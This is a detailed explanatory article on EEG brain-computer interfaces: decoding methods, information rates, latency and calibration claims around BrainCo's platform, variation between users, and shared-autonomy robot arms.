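A positive score means "left" and a negative one "right". In linear discriminant analysis, the most common version, the weights are **a** = Σ⁻¹(**μ**_L − **μ**_R), where **μ**_L and **μ**_R are the averages of the six numbers for the left and right hands, and Σ describes how much the numbers vary around those averages. A number gets a large weight if it differs a lot between the hands and otherwise stays steady. The computer then filters each new stretch of EEG, applies the stored weights and checks the sign, which takes a few milliseconds.

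CSP maximises a ratio of powers regardless of where the power comes from, so jaw tension can distort its results too. With 31 weights to fit and only 80 examples, some mixtures separate the hands by chance and fail on new data. Researchers therefore test the decoder on examples they left out when fitting it. BrainCo's software automates much of this, according to 脑极体. The user selects an algorithm, adjusts its parameters and starts the training with one click, and the program calculates the accuracy on the recorded data. Researchers can also add their own algorithms.

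### Decoding a flickering target

An SSVEP decoder can work without training examples because the researcher already knows which frequencies to expect. The usual method is canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which measures how well the EEG matches a set of artificial signals for each target. For a target flickering at 9 hertz, these are a sine and a cosine wave at 9 hertz and another pair at 18 hertz. The delay between the flicker and the brain's response differs between people, and a mixture of a sine and a cosine can match any delay.

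Two seconds of EEG from seven electrodes, sampled 250 times a second, make a table X with 500 rows and 7 columns. The reference waves for frequency f make a second table, Y_f, with 500 rows and 4 columns. CCA looks for weights **a** for the electrodes and **b** for the waves that make the two mixtures as similar as possible:

ρ(f) = the maximum, over **a** and **b**, of the correlation between X**a** and Y_f**b**

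The decoder repeats this for every target and picks the one with the highest ρ. If ρ were 0.24 for 7 hertz, 0.51 for 9 and 0.27 for 11, the decoder would output the label for 9 hertz, which the control mapping might turn into "fetch the cup".

A new user could start with this decoder as soon as the headset makes good contact, which would fit BrainCo's ten-minute promise. But it needs a long enough recording, because random noise can also resemble a sine wave over a few cycles. A 7-hertz flicker completes 14 cycles in two seconds but only three and a half in half a second. Targets at 7 and 14 hertz are also easily confused, because the response to the first includes the frequency of the second. A target near 10 hertz competes with the alpha rhythm, which grows stronger when people relax or close their eyes. Fast systems such as the 40-character speller of Chen, Wang and colleagues replace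 the pure sine waves with averages of the user's own responses, so they need training examples.

### Neural networks

In the methods above, an engineer decides which frequencies matter and how to measure them, whereas a neural network learns both from the examples. EEGNet, a small network that many laboratories use for comparison, has a similar structure to the CSP decoder. Its first layer learns frequency filters, the next learns weights for the electrodes, and later layers turn the result into a choice. Unlike the CSP decoder, EEGNet is trained by adjusting all the layers together to reduce the number of wrong answers.

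Liu and colleagues compared several decoders on recordings of five students who imagined moving the left or right hand. EEGNet was right 76.5 per cent of the time on average, a simpler neural network 72 per cent, and two classical methods, a support vector machine and a decision tree, 64 and 58 per cent. The classical methods received a summary of the signal strength at each electrode, without CSP, which probably put them at a disadvantage. In the same study, EEGNet did worse than the simpler network at identifying which of three fruits a participant was picturing.

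Accuracy also fell when four of the five students used the system live. For imagined hand movements, it dropped to 62.6 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Live control is harder because the signal has changed since the recording session, the software can't clean the data as thoroughly, and the user reacts to the robot. Accuracy on recorded data, which is all that many papers report, is therefore best read as an upper limit. Thapa and colleagues found that their transformer, a newer type of network, beat EEGNet, but they tested both on recordings of one person.

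Wearable headsets pose a further difficulty because they often have few electrodes over the area that matters. *A portable EEG signal acquisition system and a limited-electrode channel classification network* (2025), from Qufu Normal University in China, describes a network designed for SSVEP with few electrodes.

Neural networks have recently been used to decode imagined movements of single fingers, which are especially hard to tell apart at the scalp. *EEG-based brain–computer interface enables real-time robotic hand control…* (Ding et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which people imagined moving one finger and a robotic hand moved the finger that the decoder identified. The 21 participants at Carnegie Mellon University had no disability and had used BCIs before. Each first completed a session to provide training data for a personal version of EEGNet. Partway through each live session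 that followed, the team fine-tuned the network on that day's data, which improved the results.

The decoder was right 80.6 per cent of the time when choosing between the thumb and the little finger, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. With the index finger added, it was right 60.6 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. Unlike many figures in this field, these come from live control. At the three-finger rate, a person playing the piano with a robotic hand would still hit a wrong note about two times in five. The users were experienced, and newcomers might do worse. The robotic hand also only flexed its fingers and did not grasp anything.

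### Models trained on many people

A network needs many examples, but an hour of motor imagery yields only a few hundred. Language models overcame a similar shortage by first learning from huge amounts of unlabelled text. EEG researchers have tried the same approach, hiding parts of recordings from many people and training a large network to fill in the gaps. LaBraM, one well-known example from 2024, learned from about 2,500 hours of EEG. A laboratory then fine-tunes such a model with a small number of labelled examples for its own task. If this worked well, a new user would need hardly any calibration.

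Large pretrained brainwave models have so far brought only small gains. In *Are Large Brainwave Foundation Models Capable Yet?* (2025), Lee, Barmpas and colleagues fine-tuned such models on several standard tasks and found improvements of only 0.9 to 1.2 per cent over conventional networks, although the pretrained models had millions of parameters and the conventional ones thousands. *EEG Foundation Models*, a broader comparison by Dingkun Liu, Chen and colleagues (January 2026), tested 12 openly available models on 13 data sets. Specialised networks trained from scratch remained competitive on many tasks, and larger pretrained models were not reliably better than smaller ones.

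They also tried freezing the pretrained model and training only a final layer for the new task, but this was often not good enough. That is a particular problem for quick set-ups, because retraining the whole model takes more computing and makes it easier to overfit a handful of examples. Part of the problem may be that EEG data is less uniform than text. Recordings differ in the number and position of electrodes, the amplifier, the task and the shape of the head. More data and better training methods may still improve the results. BrainCo attributes the decoding to "AI algorithms" but has not said whether any of them is a pretrained model, and the reported demonstration would not have required one.

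### Bits per minute

The information transfer rate combines accuracy with the number of options and the time per selection. For N options and accuracy P, each selection conveys

B = log₂ N + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂[(1 − P)/(N − 1)] bits

The first term is the information in a perfect choice, one bit for two options and two bits for four. The other terms subtract the information lost to errors. Multiplying B by the number of selections per minute gives the rate in bits per minute. The formula assumes that the user needs all options equally often and that errors are spread evenly over the wrong ones.

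For example, a motor imagery system with two options, 80 per cent accuracy and one selection every four seconds would convey 0.278 bits per selection (1 − 0.258 − 0.464), or about 4 bits a minute. An SSVEP system with four options, 95 per cent accuracy and one selection every two seconds would convey 1.635 bits per selection (2 − 0.070 − 0.295), or about 49 bits a minute. That is roughly twelve times as much per minute, although the accuracies differ by only 15 percentage points.

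Thapa and colleagues cite two published systems that had nearly the same accuracy but sent information at different rates. One responds when the user closes their eyes, which strengthens the alpha rhythm. It was right 93.7 per cent of the time and reached 12.5 bits a minute. The other, which combines two types of neural network, was right 93.1 per cent of the time and reached 67 bits a minute.

Applied to the experiments with dry electrodes, robot arms and fingers, the formula gives these results:

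| Task | Options | Accuracy | Bits per selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flickering targets, dry electrodes (Pan and colleagues) | 3 | 80% | 0.66 |
| Imagined grasps, dry electrodes (Pan and colleagues) | 2 | 72% | 0.14 |
| Imagined hands, recorded data (Liu and colleagues) | 2 | 76.5% | 0.21 |
| Imagined hands, live (Liu and colleagues) | 2 | 62.6% | 0.05 |
| Imagined fingers, live (Ding and colleagues) | 2 | 80.6% | 0.29 |
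| Imagined fingers, live (Ding and colleagues) | 3 | 60.6% | 0.22 |

In the robot arm study, moving from recorded data to live control removed more than three quarters of the information, though the drop in accuracy looks moderate as a percentage. In the finger study, adding a third finger reduced the information in each selection, because the extra errors removed more information than the extra option added.

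A robot arm that handles the details of a grasp needs little information from the user. Choosing between a cup and an apple takes one bit, and the arm is then busy for several seconds, so a demonstration like BrainCo's can work with a low information transfer rate. Errors are a bigger problem than in spelling, because a user can delete a wrong letter but may have to wait for the arm to put back the wrong object, or clean up a spill. The information transfer rate weights both errors equally. It also measures performance only while the user is trying to select something.

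### When the wearer wants nothing

Most of the time, someone with a robot arm does not want it to move, but the decoders described above have no output for this. The linear classifier's score is practically always positive or negative, so it outputs "left" or "right" even if the wearer is daydreaming. With CCA, one correlation is always the highest, so that decoder also picks a command. A usable system also has to recognise the idle state and do nothing.

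Detecting when a command begins is harder than choosing correctly between commands. If the wearer gives 20 commands an hour and the decoder picks the wrong one 5 per cent of the time, it makes one wrong choice an hour. But to detect the start of a command, the decoder has to check the signal continuously. If it checks twice a second, it makes 7,200 checks an hour, and if it mistakes idling for a command in only 1 per cent of them, the arm receives about 72 false commands. Neighbouring checks share much of the same signal, so the errors tend to cluster and cause fewer separate false starts. Even so, to keep false commands below one an hour, the decoder would have to be right in more than 99.98 per cent of idle checks, far above the accuracies in the table.

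Idling is also hard to capture in training examples. Imagining a left-hand movement is a fairly specific activity, while a person who wants nothing from the robot may be talking, reading or reaching for a coffee. Reaching weakens the mu rhythm as imagining the movement does, so a motor imagery decoder may react to it. If the researcher recorded the "rest" examples while the wearer sat motionless in front of a cross on a screen, the decoder's training will have left out most of what people do when they idle. With SSVEP, the wearer may trigger a command by looking at a target out of curiosity or because the cup is next to it. Designers of eye-controlled computers call this kind of unintended selection the Midas touch problem, after the king who turned everything he touched into gold.

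The simplest countermeasure is a threshold. If the arm moves only when a CCA correlation reaches 0.4, a clear response of 0.51 triggers it, while correlations between 0.24 and 0.27 do not. A higher threshold prevents more false starts but makes the system miss more real commands. Many systems also wait until several checks in a row agree. With half a second between checks, waiting for four matching results delays the command by at least a second and a half. Another option is to add a separate switch, such as keeping the targets dark until the wearer imagines a movement, so that a false start would require two different errors in succession.

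A demonstration can avoid the problem of detecting an idle state if a presenter announces each grasp and the software analyses only the next few seconds. The stroke system in Suzhou did face a small version of this problem when the reporter's attention wandered and the hand stayed open, but one person's brief trial can't show how many times an hour the hand would close by mistake. The hardest test at BrainCo's booth would have been for the wearer to chat with visitors while wearing the headset, with the arm switched on. None of the launch reports describes what the arm did between grasps.

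## What "under 200 milliseconds" and "ten minutes" measure

Latency is the delay between two points, and BrainCo has not said which two points its figure of under 200 milliseconds refers to. The platform could take less than 200 milliseconds, as the company says, even if the arm starts to move more than a second after the wearer begins to think about the cup. BrainCo has also not said what the ten minutes include. They could cover only the software settings, or everything a newcomer has to do before giving the robot a command, which can take far longer.

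### From the thought to the grasp

The total delay has four parts. The headset first has to record enough EEG for a decision. The computer then processes the signal, a network carries the command to the robot, and the arm moves.

Suppose a motor imagery decoder reads the last second of EEG, produces a result every 100 milliseconds and sends a command only when three results in a row agree. The wearer starts imagining a movement at time zero. The first window that contains nothing but imagery ends one second later, and the next two results follow at 1.1 and 1.2 seconds. With plausible values for the other parts, the delays add up like this:

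| Interval | Duration | Time since the wearer began |
|---|---|---|
| Recording enough EEG for three matching results | 1,200 ms | 1.20 s |
| Computation | 10 ms | 1.21 s |
| Transmission to the robot | 40 ms | 1.25 s |
| The arm's movement to the cup and grasp | 3,000 ms | 4.25 s |

Computation and transmission take only 50 milliseconds in this example, so a company could truthfully advertise the system as responding in under 200 milliseconds. A real decoder may save a few hundred milliseconds by recognising imagery before it fills the window, but the example leaves out the half-second or so that the mu rhythm takes to start weakening.

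Published live systems use similar windows. In *Real-Time Decoding of Movement Onset and Offset for Brain-Controlled Rehabilitation Exoskeleton* (Mitra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), eight healthy volunteers used motor imagery to start and stop a motorised frame that moved their arm. The decoder read one second of EEG and updated 16 times a second. To trigger a command, its confidence had to stay above a threshold for a quarter of a second. Successful start commands came about one second after the cue on average, including the time the volunteer took to notice the cue light.

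In the finger experiment at Carnegie Mellon, Ding, Udompanyawit and colleagues (2025) also used a one-second window, updated the result every 125 milliseconds, and reported a latency of one second. They measured their 80.6 per cent accuracy with two fingers over a longer period, scoring each attempt by which robotic finger had bent furthest after three seconds. Flickering targets are not necessarily quicker. Each SSVEP selection in the live test described in *EMD-Fuzzy* (2025) used 2.5 seconds of flicker.

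Computation is rarely the bottleneck. *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026), a review, cites a neural network that classifies a stretch of EEG in about 5 milliseconds, so a faster computer would hardly help. A shorter window would reduce the delay, but it would also reduce accuracy, since 200 milliseconds contain only two cycles of a 10-hertz rhythm and fewer than one and a half cycles of a 7-hertz flicker. The P300 appears more than 200 milliseconds after the stimulus, so a window that short would miss it.

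An extra second of delay matters more when the user wants the robot to stop than when it is fetching a cup. An arm moving at 25 centimetres a second would travel another 31 centimetres during the 1.25 seconds in the example. Mitra and colleagues found that stop commands succeeded in 66 per cent of attempts in the first live session and 63 per cent in the second. In about a fifth of attempts, the decoder produced no decision in time and the frame carried the arm into a foam target. A headset-controlled robot therefore needs an emergency stop that does not depend on EEG.

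### What the 200 milliseconds could cover

BrainCo's English release gives 200 milliseconds as the upper limit for "the entire process". At its narrowest, that could mean the time from when the latest EEG sample reaches the computer to when the computer sends a command. Decoders are fast enough that 200 milliseconds would be generous for that. The figure would be more useful if it also included the wireless link from the headset and the delivery of the command to the robot, and a well-built system could still meet the limit.

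TNW interprets the "under 200 milliseconds" figure most broadly, applying it to "the whole loop". That would include the robot's movement, which alone takes far longer. Measuring from the start of the wearer's mental effort to the command is also implausible, because none of the usual control methods produces a reliable result that quickly.

BrainCo was using a similar figure before it launched the platform. *BCI tech moves beyond research labs* (Li, 2026), a China Daily article from May, reports the company's claim that its sensors decode motor intentions in roughly 200 milliseconds. This suggests that the figure refers to decoding, which would fit Chien's interpretation that the interval ends when the computer transmits the command. The article is mostly about prosthetic limbs, so the number may even come from a product that reads muscle signals. Prosthetic hands commonly decode these signals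 from windows of 100 to 300 milliseconds, so a total of about 200 would be realistic for such a product.

A visitor to the booth could have roughly measured the delay by filming the wearer's screen and the arm together and counting the frames between the cue and the arm's first movement. At 30 frames a second, 200 milliseconds is six frames, and the delay in the example would be about 38 frames.

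### What has to happen in ten minutes

In the Chinese announcement on 千龙网, BrainCo cites only the ready-made software to support its ten-minute promise to developers new to BCIs. But someone also has to fit the cap, the decoder may need calibration, and the user has to learn the mental task. The announcement doesn't include times for these steps.

Fitting the cap could take the whole ten minutes. The Suzhou institute whose stroke system the reporter tried uses a cap with 64 sponge electrodes, which staff soak in salt water. Preparing it takes five to ten minutes, according to 紫牛新闻. A therapist then has to check the electrode signals and set the strength of the electrical stimulation. A cap with 32 positions might be quicker, but the dry headsets that Roche's researchers tested took trained technicians 11 to 17 minutes.

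*BCI move* (Hammond, Rowley and colleagues, 2025) timed fitting and calibration separately. Nine children and teenagers with severe physical disabilities wore commercial headsets and drove a powered wheelchair or platform by imagining an action, such as kicking a ball. Fitting took an average of 7 minutes 46 seconds, and calibration took an average of 16 minutes 21 seconds, ranging from 3 to 42 minutes. Calibration required 6 to 12 eight-second recordings of the imagined action and as many of rest, so the recordings the team kept would have totalled little more than three minutes at most. Instructions, pauses and repeated attempts probably took up much of the rest. Healthy engineers would probably be faster, but they too would need some of that extra time.

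Other motor imagery systems need more examples. Mitra and colleagues recorded 120 trials of about 21 seconds from each volunteer, or 42 minutes excluding breaks, in a separate session before any live control. *A lower-limb motor imagery BCI using virtual reality and novel calibration strategy* (2026) describes a shorter procedure for stroke patients. They do 20 trials without feedback, then 20 in which they already control a motorised pedal device. Going by the trial times, the first half takes about eight minutes, including a two-minute recording at rest.

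*Non invasive BCI for communication* (2026), an editorial, summarises an experiment in which Crell and colleagues saved time by using a continuously rotating cue, which removed the long pauses between trials. They collected 300 examples of real movements from each participant in about 18 minutes. But when participants then chose when to move, the decoder detected only 31.8 per cent of the movements, with a limit of one false alarm a minute.

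The ten-minute claim is therefore believable for an SSVEP system that needs no calibration. An assistant could fit the cap in five minutes and choose the settings in another two or three, and the wearer could select a target soon afterwards. With motor imagery and a personal decoder, ten minutes would barely be enough even if everything went smoothly, unless the time spent fitting the cap wasn't counted.

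Learning the mental task can take much longer than any of the technical steps. Participants in the finger experiment had each practised with a BCI for about two hours beforehand. *Adaptive Neural Reorganization Enables Real-Time Finger-Level Robotic Control* (Ding, Karrenbach and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with nine stroke survivors who were new to BCIs. They practised moving a cursor for two sessions, recorded examples for two more and then controlled the robotic hand live in seven. By the end, accuracy was 84 per cent with two fingers and 61 per cent with three, about the same as for the experienced healthy users in the first experiment. Practice probably doesn't fully explain these results, because the team also widened the decoder's frequency range for the last two sessions. Choosing between a cup and an apple by imagining the left or right hand should be easier to learn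 than controlling separate fingers of one hand.

### How much users differ

Even with enough time, some people never gain good control of a motor imagery system. Researchers often call this "BCI illiteracy" and usually define it as accuracy below 70 per cent in a two-option task. At 70 per cent, each selection conveys only 0.12 bits.

Estimates of how many people fall short vary widely. *EEG-based brain–computer interface with immersive virtual reality for phantom limb pain* (2026) cites 15 to 30 per cent for motor imagery and related methods, while *Analyzing and computing humans by means of the brain using Brain-Computer Interfaces* cites 20 to 40 per cent for BCIs in general. Large motor imagery experiments have found shares at or above the upper end of these ranges. In *Large-Scale Assessment of a Fully Automatic Co-Adaptive Motor Imagery-Based Brain Computer Interface* (2016), 61 of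 151 beginners, or 40 per cent, stayed at or below the threshold in their first session. Of those 61, 16 did no better than guessing, and the other 45 had some control but not enough to be of much use for directing a robot.

*EEG dataset and OpenBMI toolbox for three BCI paradigms* (2019) allows a direct comparison, because the same 54 people tried all three common control paradigms in two sessions:

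| Paradigm | Required accuracy | Below it, session 1 | Below it, session 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor imagery | 70% | 56% | 52% |
| P300 | 90% | 11% | 11% |
| SSVEP | 90% | 13% | 7% |

The visual methods worked for far more people despite the stricter threshold. No participant failed with all three methods, so a laboratory that offers a choice can probably find one that suits almost any healthy volunteer. This is a good reason for BrainCo to include both motor imagery and SSVEP.

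The term "illiteracy" is disputed because it implies that the user is at fault. *Autonomous Parameter Adjustment for SSVEP-Based BCIs with a Novel BCI Wizard* keeps the term but notes the objection that the software has failed to classify the user's signals. The shares in the table support this objection to some extent, since the motor imagery figures come from a conventional CSP decoder and a better one might have brought more people over the threshold. The cut-off is also somewhat arbitrary, as a person at 69 per cent has nearly the same control as one at 71. People can also improve. Wimpff, Zerfowski and Yang (2025) point out in *Tailoring deep learning for real-time brain-computer interfaces* that some users who show promising brain responses in an initial screening but fail during motor imagery might succeed with better training.

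Screening also affects published accuracies. For the first finger experiment, Ding, Udompanyawit and colleagues recruited 49 people, ten of whom withdrew because of scheduling conflicts. The team excluded another 18 who did not exceed 70 per cent accuracy when they moved or imagined moving their fingers in the preliminary sessions. The 80.6 per cent is an average for the remaining 21, just over half of those who did not withdraw. The team reasonably wanted to find out what capable users can do, but the result can't be used to predict how a randomly chosen engineer would perform. A trade fair demonstration has the same limitation, because the exhibitor can pick an operator for whom the system works well.

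### Learning from other people's brains

Developers can shorten calibration by training the decoder on recordings from other people, a method called transfer learning. The same imagined movement looks somewhat different in each person's EEG, so a general decoder usually performs worse than a personal one. Developers can adjust the general decoder with a small amount of data from the new user.

In *Leveraging Transfer Learning and User-Specific Updates for Rapid Training of BCI Decoders*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this on recordings from six people at the University of California, Irvine. They trained a small neural network on five people's recordings, updated it with a tenth of the sixth person's data (about 3.3 minutes per experiment) and tested it on the rest of that person's data. They repeated this with each person as the new user. For comparison, they trained a simpler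 classifier on only that tenth of the new user's data.

| Data used for training | Eyes open or closed | Rest or pumping a fist | All three states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five other people | 84% | 63% | 61% |
| A tenth of the new user's data | 89% | 60% | 72% |
| Both | 94% | 82% | 83% |

The fist task shows the benefit most clearly. Neither source of data was much better than guessing on its own, but together they reached 82 per cent. But the results are probably optimistic for a new user at the start of a session. The participants moved their fists rather than imagining the movement, which produces a stronger signal, and the team drew the tenth at random from the whole recording. A real calibration would use only the first few minutes, and the signal could change afterwards.

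Ding, Udompanyawit and colleagues tested a related method live, fine-tuning each person's own decoder partway through a session. They kept the network's first four layers fixed and retrained the others on that day's attempts. The updated decoder always came second, so practice could have explained the gain in accuracy. But when the team ran the older decoder on the later recordings, it did worse. Judging by the trial times, collecting the day's data for two fingers took about 13 minutes, so the method improves accuracy but does not allow a ten-minute start.

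The 2026 experiment with stroke survivors used the same procedure, but Ding, Karrenbach and colleagues found no significant difference between the original and updated decoders. The experiment had only nine participants, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. Together, the two experiments suggest that updating a decoder on the same day can help, but not dependably for every group of users.

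A decoder can also adapt continuously while someone uses it. The 151 beginners in the 2016 experiment had no separate calibration session. The system gave them feedback from the first trial and adjusted to them as they practised. Average accuracy later in the session was 78 per cent in Berlin and 72 per cent in Würzburg. This is probably the best evidence that a newcomer can start using motor imagery without calibration, but 40 per cent of the beginners stayed at or below the threshold, so starting early does not guarantee good control.

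Adaptation can go wrong if the decoder learns from a one-sided sample. EEG drifts from day to day, partly because the electrodes never sit in exactly the same place. Mitra and colleagues corrected for this by continually recentring the signal on its recent average. During live control, that average came only from periods when volunteers were trying to give a command, so the correction made the command look more like the normal state. When the team reanalysed the recordings using the quiet seconds before each trial as the reference, the probability that the decoder would score a random "start" example higher than a random "rest" example rose from 0.55, barely above chance, to 0.87. They have yet to test the new correction live.

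Developers may already be able to omit calibration for devices that read muscle signals. *Is User Calibration Still Necessary for Continuous Myoelectric Control?* (2026) describes a live test in which 16 people moved to targets using decoders that read muscle activity. The best decoder trained only on data from 306 other people matched the calibrated decoders in the share of targets reached and produced better paths. A decoder's accuracy on recorded data did not predict the share of targets people reached with it, so higher accuracy on recordings after calibration is not evidence of better live control. The result is encouraging for BrainCo's prosthetic hands, but EEG signals are much weaker, and live experiments with them have not yet shown a comparable result.

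## How the robot completes the action

A wearer who chooses between a cup and an apple gives the system at most one bit, but the arm needs many numbers to carry out the choice. *An Augmented Reality Brain-Robot Interface for Generalist Robot Arm Manipulation* (Zhang, Dossa and colleagues, 2026) describes an arm that takes 18 seconds on average to bring a mug to a seated person's face. Its software issues 12.5 instructions a second, each with seven numbers for the gripper's movement, rotation and opening, or about 1,600 numbers in all. A headset system that conveys 49 bits a minute, like the fast SSVEP example, would supply only about 15 bits in that time.

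Shared autonomy gets around this shortage by letting the person set the goal while the robot works out the movements. It also gives the decoder fewer chances to make an error. Suppose a user steers the arm to a cup through ten left-or-right decisions, and the decoder gets each one right 80 per cent of the time. All ten will be right in about 11 per cent of attempts (0.8¹⁰). If the user makes a single decision, "cup", and the robot does the rest, the arm sets off for the right object 80 per cent of the time.

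The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of shared autonomy, because a user who steers can undo a wrong step. If each right step cancels a wrong one, ten steps of progress take about 17 decisions on average (10 ÷ (0.8 − 0.2)), or more than a minute at one decision every four seconds.

### From a choice to a grasp

The system first needs a list of things to choose from, which usually comes from a camera. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *EEG-Driven AR-Robot System for Zero-Touch Grasping Manipulation*, attached a marker to each object for the camera to recognise. Zhang, Dossa and colleagues used OWLv2, a neural network that can find objects in a picture from their names without being trained on the particular mug or drawer. Somebody still has to supply the names, so even with a clear brain signal, the user can't choose the mug if "mug" is not on the list.

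The user then picks an entry from the list with a brain signal. In *NOIR*, Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2023) used SSVEP for this. They showed the camera picture on a screen and made each object in it flicker at its own rate, so the user chose a cup by looking at its image. With a further signal, the user can choose what to do with the object, such as picking it up or pushing it.

Next, the robot has to work out where the object is relative to its own base. In the system that Wang and colleagues built, a camera sits at the end of the arm and moves with the gripper. The software knows the marker's real size, so it can calculate the marker's distance and tilt from the positions of its corners in the picture. It then multiplies three matrices, each of which describes a position and a rotation:

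T(base to object) = T(base to gripper) × T(gripper to camera) × T(camera to object)

The software calculates the gripper's position from the joint angles and the object's position relative to the camera from the picture. A one-off calibration measures how the camera is mounted on the arm, so the software can combine the two positions to locate the object. It then sets four points for the gripper: well above the object, just above it, at the object, and above that spot again to check that the grip holds. Inverse kinematics, a standard calculation in robotics, finds the joint angles for each point. The arm moves quickly at first and slows as it approaches the object. The gripper keeps the same orientation throughout, which works for small upright objects but would not suit a cup lying on its side.

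A learned policy replaces these hand-written steps with a neural network that turns camera pictures directly into movements. Zhang, Dossa and colleagues started from π0.5, a publicly available policy, and trained it further on 410 demonstrations. One person recorded these, about 90 minutes' worth, by controlling the arm with a gamepad. The policy plans 25 small movements, carries out ten and then plans again from new pictures. That takes 0.8 seconds, so the arm can adjust fairly quickly if somebody nudges the mug.

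### Blending the user's commands with the robot's

A robot can also help while the user steers. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms*, write the command that reaches the arm as a weighted average:

**a** = (1 − γ)**h** + γ**w**

Here **h** is the user's command, **w** is the command from the robot's own program, and γ is the amount of help, from 0 (the user has full control) to 1 (the robot has full control). Suppose the cup is straight ahead, but noise in the EEG makes the decoded command 8 centimetres a second forward and 6 to the right. The robot's program would move the arm straight forward at 10 centimetres a second. With γ at 0.75, the arm moves 9.5 centimetres a second forward and 1.5 to the right, so most of the drift disappears.

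The program can only help if it has some idea of the goal. It starts with a probability for each object and updates it with every command:

P(g | h₁, …, h_t) ∝ P(g) × P(h₁ | x₁, g) × … × P(h_t | x_t, g)

In this formula, g is a possible goal and x is the position of the arm when the command arrives. A command counts in favour of the cup if it points towards the cup at a sensible speed. Suppose the cup and the apple are equally likely at first, and each of three commands is twice as likely to come from someone who wants the cup as from someone who wants the apple. The odds for the cup rise to 8 to 1, a probability of 89 per cent. With EEG, this calculation can easily overstate the probability, because neighbouring results share much of the same signal and three of them may contain little more evidence than one.

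Farhadi and colleagues prove, under some assumptions about how useful the help is, that the best γ falls as the goal becomes less certain and rises as obstacles leave less room. Their method learns to adjust γ accordingly. In tests without EEG, it improved success rates by 36 per cent and path efficiency by 87 per cent over unassisted control. An EEG user might gain more, because unassisted EEG control is so poor, but the program would also have worse evidence of the goal.

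Johannes Lee, Jonathan Kao and others at the University of California, Los Angeles, tested an AI "copilot" with EEG in a 2025 study in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. According to UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025), an announcement from the university's engineering school, the four participants included one person paralysed from the waist down. They moved a cursor to eight targets, holding it on each for half a second, and used a robot arm to move four blocks to marked positions. The EEG decoder turned brain signals into continuous movement, while a camera-based program inferred where the user was heading and helped them get there.

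The paralysed participant moved the four blocks in about six and a half minutes with the copilot, but could not complete the task without it. The review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* puts his success rate on the arm task at 93 per cent with the copilot. It also reports that the rate of hitting cursor targets rose 2.1-fold for the healthy participants and 3.9-fold for him.

The gain is large, but it is hard to tell how much of the 93 per cent came from the user. A program that detects the four blocks and has information on where they may go could do much of the job from an imprecise signal. Running the copilot on scrambled EEG would show how much it can do alone, but UCLA's account includes no such run. The result is also further from practical use than it sounds, because someone paralysed from the waist down can usually move blocks by hand. People who can't use their arms would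 need the system more, but only testing it with them can show whether they would do as well.

### Choosing an object and an action

NOIR, the Stanford system with the flickering objects, divides an intention into what, how and where. After looking at an object for ten seconds, the user chooses an action by imagining movement of the left hand, the right hand or the legs, or by resting. The user then imagines left- or right-hand movements to move a cursor to the exact spot for the action, one direction at a time. The decoders for imagined movement need ten minutes of calibration.

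Three healthy people completed 15 tabletop tasks with a robot arm, such as wiping up a spill, ironing a cloth and cutting a banana. One user did another five, including cooking sukiyaki and, with a robot on wheels, watering a plant. They performed all 20 tasks live. Tasks took from 3 to 43 minutes, with an average of 20, and users needed an average of 1.83 attempts to complete each one.

The decoder was right 81 per cent of the time when choosing among four objects but only 42 per cent when choosing among four actions. The formula for the information transfer rate gives 1.0 bit per object choice and 0.1 per action choice. The user could still complete a task of a dozen steps by rejecting wrong results with a frown or a clenched jaw, a muscle signal that the electrodes picked up every time. A choice that is right 42 per cent of the time needs 2.4 tries on average if the user can reject every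 mistake. Errors therefore made the task slower instead of making it fail, and deciding and decoding took up 80 per cent of the total time.

Tasks failed when users chose the wrong action or spot and left the scene needing to be reset by hand. None failed because of a decoding error. That reliability depended on a muscle, so Zhang, Lee and colleagues are not quite right when they write that participants relied solely on brain signals.

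NOIR gave its users a fair amount of freedom. The arm could not pick up a book lying flat, so users pushed the book to the edge of the table and had the arm grasp it from the side. A system that offered only "fetch the book" would not have allowed this. Handing more of the task to the robot saves time but limits the user to what the robot's engineers have foreseen.

*NOIR 2.0* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to reduce the number of choices the user has to make. After one demonstration of a task, a vision-language model (an AI model that processes pictures and text) uses a picture of the table to propose the next object and action. Its proposals were right 83 per cent of the time in live use. Better decoding also raised the accuracy of action choices from 42 to 61 per cent. Together, the changes reduced the average time for three tasks from 14.7 minutes to 8.0. Nearly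 all of the reduction came from the decoding, since the average was already 8.3 minutes without the proposals. For pouring tea, the proposals increased the time from 8.9 minutes to 12.6. Only one person took part, so these differences may be partly due to chance.

### Augmented reality and gaze

Augmented reality adds computer graphics to a live view of the room, so the user doesn't have to look back and forth between the robot and a separate menu. In Wang and colleagues' system, a smartphone shows a virtual block on each object. The user moves between blocks by imagining an object moving left or right, and confirms a choice by imagining it rising. The arm then works without further input.

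In live tests with only three healthy volunteers, aged 22 to 24, the arm grasped the chosen object in 35 of 36 trials, with three to five objects on the table. The one failure was a decoding error. A trial took about 40 seconds, with 15 to choose, 9 to plan and 15 to move. In a separate test with the arm switched off, selection accuracy was 97 per cent when the virtual block swayed in the direction the user was imagining, and 76 per cent without any graphics.

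These accuracies are much higher than most motor imagery systems reach. They are more surprising because the headset, an Emotiv EPOC X, is a consumer model whose 14 electrodes do not include C3 or C4, the positions over the hand areas. The team kept only frequencies from 8 to 16 hertz but reported no separate eye or muscle recordings, so the signal may have come partly from small movements of the eyes or face.

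In a system from Zhang, Dossa and colleagues at the Tokyo company Araya, the user chooses an object by looking at it for three seconds, wearing an augmented-reality headset with an eye tracker over an EEG cap. Two options then appear beside the object. Imagining a push with the left arm selects "Place", and imagining a pull with the right selects "Use", which means bringing a mug to the user's face, for example, or opening a drawer.

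Eighteen healthy people tested the system live, after a calibration of 48 examples and up to five minutes of practice. They drank from a mug and put it in a rack, put a spoon in a drawer, and put a plate in an oven. Everyone completed all three tasks. The arm failed twice, both times while putting the mug away, and the two users repeated the command. Average times for the three tasks ranged from 112 to 132 seconds.

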